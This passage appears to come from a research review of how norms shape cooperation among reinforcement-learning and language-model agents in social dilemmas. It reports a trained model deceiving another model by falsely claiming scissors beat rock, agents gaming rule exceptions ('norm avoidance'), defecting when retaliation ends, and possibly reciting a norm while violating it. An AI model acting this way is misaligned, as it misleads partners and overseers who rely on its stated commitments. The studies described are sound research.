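A designer may know what a group should achieve without knowing which actions to forbid. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, start from a measure of the whole group's performance in Harvest, such as total reward or equality. They compare pairs of finished games and train a network to assign rewards to individual actions so that the better game has the higher sum. If the sums are s₁ and s₂, the predicted probability that game 1 is better is

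exp(s₁) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)]

With sums of 3 and 1, this is 0.88. Agents learn from the network's rewards instead of from their own apples, and the new games they play are used for further comparisons. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also compared pairs of games but designed the features of their reward function by hand.

Agents trained with a standard actor-critic method, using their own apples as the reward, stripped the orchard and never recovered. Agents trained on rewards predicted by a network learned to harvest sustainably. In one version, the network learned, without being programmed to, to give a lower reward for eating an apple with no others beside it. A second version, trained on individual agents' records instead of the whole group's, did not learn this distinction but produced similar group results. Good group behaviour therefore does not show that the network has learned the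 rule a person would have written.

The comparison with selfish learners provides little evidence of how agents with conflicting interests would respond to regulation. Agents trained on predicted rewards no longer gain anything simply from collecting apples for themselves, so the designer has removed much of the dilemma. A group trained directly on its total reward would have been a closer comparison. Caftory and colleagues describe the method as a proof of concept, tested in one environment with fixed measures and similar agents.

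### From written norm to trained agent

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, combines written norms, reasoning about exceptions and reinforcement learning. The title refers to the puppet who pursues rewards while a cricket advises him on right and wrong. Applied to the river norm, the method would work as follows:

1. The environment attaches facts to each state, such as "34 per cent of the river is dirty".
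2. Constitutive norms, which define what counts as what, translate the facts into the terms of the rule. For example, anything above 30 per cent counts as "polluted".
3. Regulative norms state what is obligatory or forbidden, here that a cleaner must clean a polluted river.
4. Advisers representing different stakeholders give arguments for and against applying the norm. "The cleaner is injured" might defeat the obligation, and another argument might restore it.
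5. A judging component decides whether the agent has violated a norm and turns the verdict into a number.
6. The learner puts compliance first and uses the reward to choose among actions that are equally compliant.

The last step prevents the agent from accepting a violation in exchange for a larger reward. With strict priority, the taxi would not speed for any fare if it had a more compliant alternative. But a learner can only estimate future violations, so a tiny error in its estimates could outweigh a large reward.

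Writing down every exception is laborious, so Alcaraz adds an algorithm that extracts exceptions from records of behaviour, though the designer still has to supply the norm. Alcaraz tested the architecture on a simulated taxi, which had to follow norms while doing its job but did not have to sustain cooperation with other learners.

*Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019) suggests another option, which is to include in the agent's observations the norm and what its terms refer to. This makes the observations larger and learning harder. The paper also describes norms in terms of abstract roles, acts and objects, so that a policy learned for one robot can transfer to another in the same role.

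### A rule that agents can look up

*Altared Environments* lets agents consult a public statement of what is punishable. It uses a version of Allelopathic Harvest, the game in which agents do best if they all plant berries of one colour. An "altar" in the middle of the map shows the approved colour, red. When an agent steps on the altar, the image on it goes into a memory slot and becomes part of what the agent observes.

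Any agent could punish another, which cost the target 10 points. The researchers compared three settings:

- **Free sanctioning.** The punisher gained and lost nothing, whatever the target had planted.
- **Hidden rule.** The punisher gained 10 points for hitting an agent that was not marked red, and lost 10 for hitting one that was. Agents could learn the rule only from these points.
- **Altar.** The points were the same as under the hidden rule, but agents could also visit the altar.

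Groups with the altar earned the most, not counting what agents gained or lost by punishing others. No colour came to dominate under free sanctioning. Red filled more than 95 per cent of the field under both the hidden rule and the altar, but several agents in the hidden-rule group still planted other colours or nothing. Agents in that group largely stopped punishing one another, whereas agents with an altar increasingly punished the right targets.

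It is less clear that the agents had learned to read the altar. It showed red in every game, so they never had to respond to a different color. Agents would have to use the display if the altar sometimes showed green during training, but the researchers leave altars that change color to future work. The altar's only authority also came from the points agents received for punishing as it prescribed.

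The rules a human group enforces can differ from the ones it announces. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) concludes that agents will often have to learn how rules work in practice, even if they have a formal list. *Normative Modules* (2024) tests this with simulated agents that must work out which of several institutions a group treats as authoritative. Agents with a component for this task adapted faster than agents without it, and were better at ignoring an institution whose announcements nobody followed.

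### Who decides what counts as polluted?

Agents that agree on the wording of the river norm, and understand it correctly, can still disagree about whether it applies. Suppose the river has 100 squares and 32 are dirty. One agent sees a stretch of 20 squares, 4 of them dirty, estimates the pollution at 20 per cent and concludes that it has no duty to clean. Another sees a stretch of 20 squares, 10 of them dirty, estimates 50 per cent and punishes the first agent for not cleaning.

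Most experiments avoid this problem by leaving the decision to a program with complete information. Contracts in Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments take effect without anyone having to prove a breach. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), a study of language-model agents that can report one another, likewise assumes an oracle that determines whether an agent has broken a norm. Outside a simulation, a group could designate an official sensor to measure the river, but agents would then have a reason to clean only the water around it.

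Norms can also conflict. Suppose a cleaner can reach the river in time only by walking through a neighbour's apple trees, which the property rule forbids. A filter that enforces the property rule makes the cleaner miss the deadline. If the cleaner is instead fined 2 for trespassing and 5 for failing to clean, it learns to trespass, so the sizes of the fines determine which norm takes priority, whether or not the designer intended that. Alcaraz's advisers could also argue for an exception that lets cleaners cross private land in an emergency.

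Exceptions give learners another way to comply with a rule while defeating its purpose. In Oldenburg and Tan's world, the river norm applies only to agents that look like cleaners. If agents could change their appearance, a cleaner might learn to look like a farmer whenever the river became polluted, avoiding both the work and the violation. Alcaraz calls this kind of gaming "norm avoidance" and notes that putting compliance ahead of reward, as earlier norm-guided learners did, does not prevent it. Putting compliance first even gives a learner a strong reason to look for exceptions.

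A ban on changing appearance would stop the trick, but it would also stop a cleaner who wants to become a farmer because the group needs more farmers. The two cases look the same in a record of actions and differ only in why the agent made the change. Alcaraz doubts that more careful drafting would solve the problem, since designers have repeatedly overlooked conceptual flaws in other software.

A rule may be bad for some of the people it affects even if agents follow it exactly as intended. Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, imagine a company that asks a panel in western Europe which norms a robot receptionist should follow. The panel may include the custom of uncovering one's face at work, and the robot will then ask visitors to remove garments that some Muslim women wear for religious reasons. Asking a panel can also be paternalistic, because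 its members choose norms that they think will be good for other people. In one of the paper's examples, a robot ignores any command containing a swear word, so its users have to follow a rule of polite speech that they never agreed to.

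## Do language-model agents close the gap?

A language model can state the fairness rule (never defect against a partner who has just cooperated) before it has played a round. Language-model agents might therefore combine a strategy that earns rewards with a norm they can state. To do so, a model must be able to state the norm, follow it even when defecting would earn more reward, and keep following it after further training on reward.

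The evidence for these abilities is uneven. Language models readily state norms in experiments, but whether they cooperate when defecting would bring a higher reward depends on the model, the game and even the length of the game history in the prompt. Training on reward can remove a model's cooperative behaviour, but the agents in those experiments had no stated norm, so the experiments did not test whether training would remove one.

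### Training on reward

A language-model agent reads a description of the game and its history, and writes its move as text. Piche and colleagues trained such agents on three two-player games, each ten rounds long:

- **A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.** Mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each. A lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. The prompt did not name the game and called the moves A and B, because the models had probably met the Prisoner's Dilemma in their training data.
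- **Split No-Comm.** The players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and the two players value at least one kind differently. Both can see all the values.
- **Trust-and-Split.** The players divide ten coins. Each has a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the higher hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both propose how many coins to keep.

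If the players ask for more items than there are, the program divides them in proportion to the requests. Suppose the player with the higher hand in Trust-and-Split asks for all ten coins. If the other asks for none, the first player earns 100. If the other also asks for ten, each gets five coins, which are worth 50 to the first player and 5 to the second. By asking for none, the player with the lower hand gives up 5 and its partner gains 50, as in a donation game where the benefit is ten times the cost. The hands change every round, so each player is sometimes the one who should hold back.

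Piche and colleagues first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, as independent learners. All of them became greedy in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model's rewards started above the level of mutual defection and then drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before falling back, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins.

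Greedy training also taught a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to exploit a much larger OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights stayed fixed. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to gain at the larger model's expense in Trust-and-Split. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, which made its hand appear to be the higher one, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. In one published exchange, the larger model's reasoning dealt with arithmetic and did not mention the possibility that its partner was lying. A single training run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result. Both target models ran at low reasoning effort and might have resisted better at a higher setting.

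### Training for reciprocity

Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen agents with Advantage Alignment, the opponent-shaping method that rewards or punishes a partner according to how well the agent has been doing. The agents played about half their training games against stored earlier versions of themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of these agents averaged 2.96 per round out of a possible 3. Without the Advantage Alignment term, the average fell to 1.0. The table gives average rewards per round in the other games, with the first-named agent's reward listed first.

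| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

The best possible averages are 127.5 in Split No-Comm and 50 in Trust-and-Split. Pairs of Advantage Alignment agents came fairly close to these averages. They also lost little to greedy partners, whereas cooperative agents lost a lot. In published exchanges, Advantage Alignment agents retaliated against greedy moves and returned to cooperation when their partner did. A new selfish agent learned to cooperate when the researchers trained it against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent.

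But the Advantage Alignment agents also took more than their share from cooperative partners, which an observer applying the fairness rule would count as a breach. Training was also unreliable. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, earning about 27.5, so the other six must have averaged about 46. All three runs with Olmo, a model from another family, broke down and produced malformed text. Varied training partners helped in Split No-Comm, where agents trained without the stored versions earned only 82.7. Weis and colleagues likewise needed varied partners to get cooperation from much smaller networks.

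Piche and colleagues also gave an untrained model a written instruction to play tit-for-tat. The prompt explained what counted as cooperating and defecting in each game and stressed that following the strategy was crucial. The model played much like tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the other games it did not cooperate as robustly as the Advantage Alignment agents. One likely reason is that tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma only requires copying a letter, while in Trust-and-Split the agent has to judge whether its partner lied or asked for too much. A larger model might apply the same instruction better.

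### Shaping another model's learning

A language model can also learn to steer what another one learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) paired two copies of Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model. One, the naive learner, updated its weights after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games. The shaper's prompt included a running count of each outcome, so it could learn how its play changed the naive learner's behaviour.

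In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two naive learners ended up defecting and each earned 1 per round. A shaper earned 3.96 against a naive learner, which earned 0.10. The naive learner would have earned at least 1 by always defecting, so it did worse than the victims of ordinary extortion. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the other agent cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to zero. The result was similar whether the naive learner initially cooperated 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time.

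Shaping produced cooperation when the shaper preferred it. In the Stag Hunt, naive learners paired with each other averaged a payoff of 1.30 because nine of ten runs settled on the safe but less rewarding choice. With a shaper, each agent earned 3.96. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues had to change the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation became its best outcome. Both agents then cooperated, and the naive learner earned 2.86 instead of 1. Rewarding the shaper for the pair's total payoff did not work, because the shaper then had a reason to cooperate even with a defector, so its partner was free to defect.

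The agents in these games answered with a single word or letter and exchanged no messages, so their ability to state a norm played no part in the exploitation or the cooperation.

### Norms that agents write

In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, language models shared a fishing lake and talked between rounds. They cooperated better when the prompt explained what would happen if everyone overfished. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) left out such explanations, so its agents had to discover the consequences of fishing for themselves.

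Each agent needed a fixed amount of food each round. It decided how hard to fish and could give up some of its own resources to punish others. At the end of each round, every agent proposed a norm in its own words. The group voted, and the winning text appeared in everyone's prompt in the next round. A run ended when the fish ran out, when an agent starved or after 50 rounds.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the voted norm helped by removing parts of the set-up. They used three models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B), slow- and fast-growing fish stocks, and selfish, altruistic and mixed groups.

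| What the agents had | Average survival in rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither a shared norm nor news of others' success | 16.2 |
| News of others' success | 17.6 |
| A voted norm | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23 |

(The last figure follows from the other three and the overall average of 21.0.) Agreeing on a norm helped more than seeing how successful others were. Combining the two seems to have worked less well than the norm alone, perhaps because the agents that overfished looked successful until the stock collapsed. The benefit of a norm also depended on the model. With a voted norm alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds and the other groups averaged 32.3.

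A norm can also be too strict, because agents that fish too little starve. With fast-growing fish, groups of Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o kept cautious norms and typically lasted about 30 rounds. DeepSeek-R1 groups adjusted their targets, cautiously raised them after round 40, and often reached the 50-round limit. These figures don't measure how often agents obeyed their norms. The agents judged compliance themselves, and a vague norm such as "preserve the lake" does not specify how many fish are too many.

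### Comparing words with contributions

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, compared what agents said with what they did. Twelve agents played a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. Each agent received 10 units per round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable. These questions correspond to the empirical and normative expectations in Bicchieri's account of norms.

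An agent that had contributed less than it called acceptable tended to give more in the next round. Across the four models, each unit of this gap predicted an increase of 0.21 units. An agent that gave 4 units and called 6 acceptable would thus be expected to give about 0.4 units more in the next round. The increase per unit was 0.66 for Mistral agents but only 0.01 for GPT-4o-mini agents, too small to distinguish from zero. A quarter of GPT-4o-mini's answers gave no clear standard.

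The set-up encouraged this agreement between what the agents said and what they did. Each agent saw its own answers in its next prompt and had instructions to take expectations into account. Just asking the questions raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 units, depending on the model. The study therefore shows that most of these models partly follow a standard when reminded of it, but it does not show that they would do so without the reminder.

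Agents that agreed in conversation did not necessarily contribute more. When the agents discussed what to do, 98 per cent of their messages in the last rounds expressed agreement. But adding discussion did not reliably raise contributions in runs where the researchers already asked about expectations, and it lowered them by about 1 unit among Mistral agents.

Shared standards survived some disruption. The researchers replaced four of the twelve agents with newcomers whose stated standard was half the group's. When the newcomers joined after 20 rounds, they had nearly closed the gap within five more. Some of the gap remained when they joined after only 10 rounds, which suggests that longer-established standards were harder to disturb.

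Muralidharan and colleagues also cite *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) as evidence that groups of language models can develop shared conventions without central direction. Keeping a convention is a weaker test of cooperation than contributing to a public good, where each agent gains by defecting.

### Reasoning and free-riding

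Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and several studies have tested whether this reasoning makes them more or less cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested models in a single round of a four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2. The table shows how many times out of 100 they contributed.

| Models compared | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
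|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 99 | 93 |

GPT-4o and o1 may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps. With 15 steps, it contributed 33 times out of 100 instead of 96. However, GPT-4o had generated the steps, and in one published example the last step was to ensure self-interest, which may have made it more likely to keep its money.

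Keeping the money earns an agent the most in a single round, so these results need not reflect a failure of reasoning. But the o1 agents also did badly in repeated play, where groups of four earned an average of 740 points over ten rounds, compared with 3,932 for groups of four GPT-4o agents. In mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners, but the GPT-4o agents contributed less as the game went on.

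*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference when agents could choose to join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. Seven agents each received 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds. Models without reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. But more reasoning did not always mean less cooperation, since o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. All the models rewarded others more often than they punished them, whereas people in a comparable experiment punished more often.

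Newer reasoning models respond strongly to how their partners behave. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 averaged a cooperation score of 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones. They also cooperated more with partners that had a good reputation. This looks more like reciprocity than like the near-total free-riding of some earlier reasoning models, although the games were different.

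Cooperation rates also vary by developer. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models and found that Anthropic's models cooperated in 69 to 72 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds, while Google's ranged from 8 to 57 per cent. Some models cooperated for most of a ten-round game and defected in the last round, when their partner could no longer retaliate.

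Models also differ from people in how their contributions change over time. People usually contribute less over repeated rounds of a public goods game. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), only one of eleven models did the same, while seven ended up contributing more than at the start and three did not change.

A model's cooperation can also depend on details that no sensible norm would mention. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds appeared in the prompt and had the models answer without explicit reasoning. In one of the four dilemmas, Llama 4 Scout cooperated 100 per cent of the time with no history, 0.2 per cent with one past round, 99.3 per cent with three and 0 per cent with five. In another dilemma, it cooperated in practically every round at every history length. Even if such a model stated the same norm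 each time, the norm would not predict its moves.

Language-model agents may fail to cooperate even when they understand the situation. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help one another without giving anything up, yet some withheld help. The researchers examined 8,807 pieces of the agents' private reasoning and attributed these failures mostly to deliberate strategy. OpenAI's o3, for example, often wrote about leverage and its bargaining position. The researchers acknowledge that this written reasoning may justify a choice rather than cause it. The same doubt applies when an agent cites a norm as its reason for cooperating.

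### Training a model that has a norm

These studies of reasoning measure how models behave by default, because the prompts generally do not give them a norm to follow. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* comes closer to testing whether agents still follow a stated norm after further training. Its agents had the norms in their prompts, but agents fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code broke them substantially more often than agents fine-tuned on good advice and secure code. The fine-tuning data was unrelated to the norms, and the researchers did not train the agents on rewards from a social dilemma.

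Researchers could test the effect of reward directly by putting the fairness rule in the prompt of Piche and colleagues' agents, training each agent on its own reward, and comparing its moves with the rule it recites. If only the moves affect the reward, the reward does not directly favor changing what the agent recites, so the agent could learn to defect and still recite the rule correctly.
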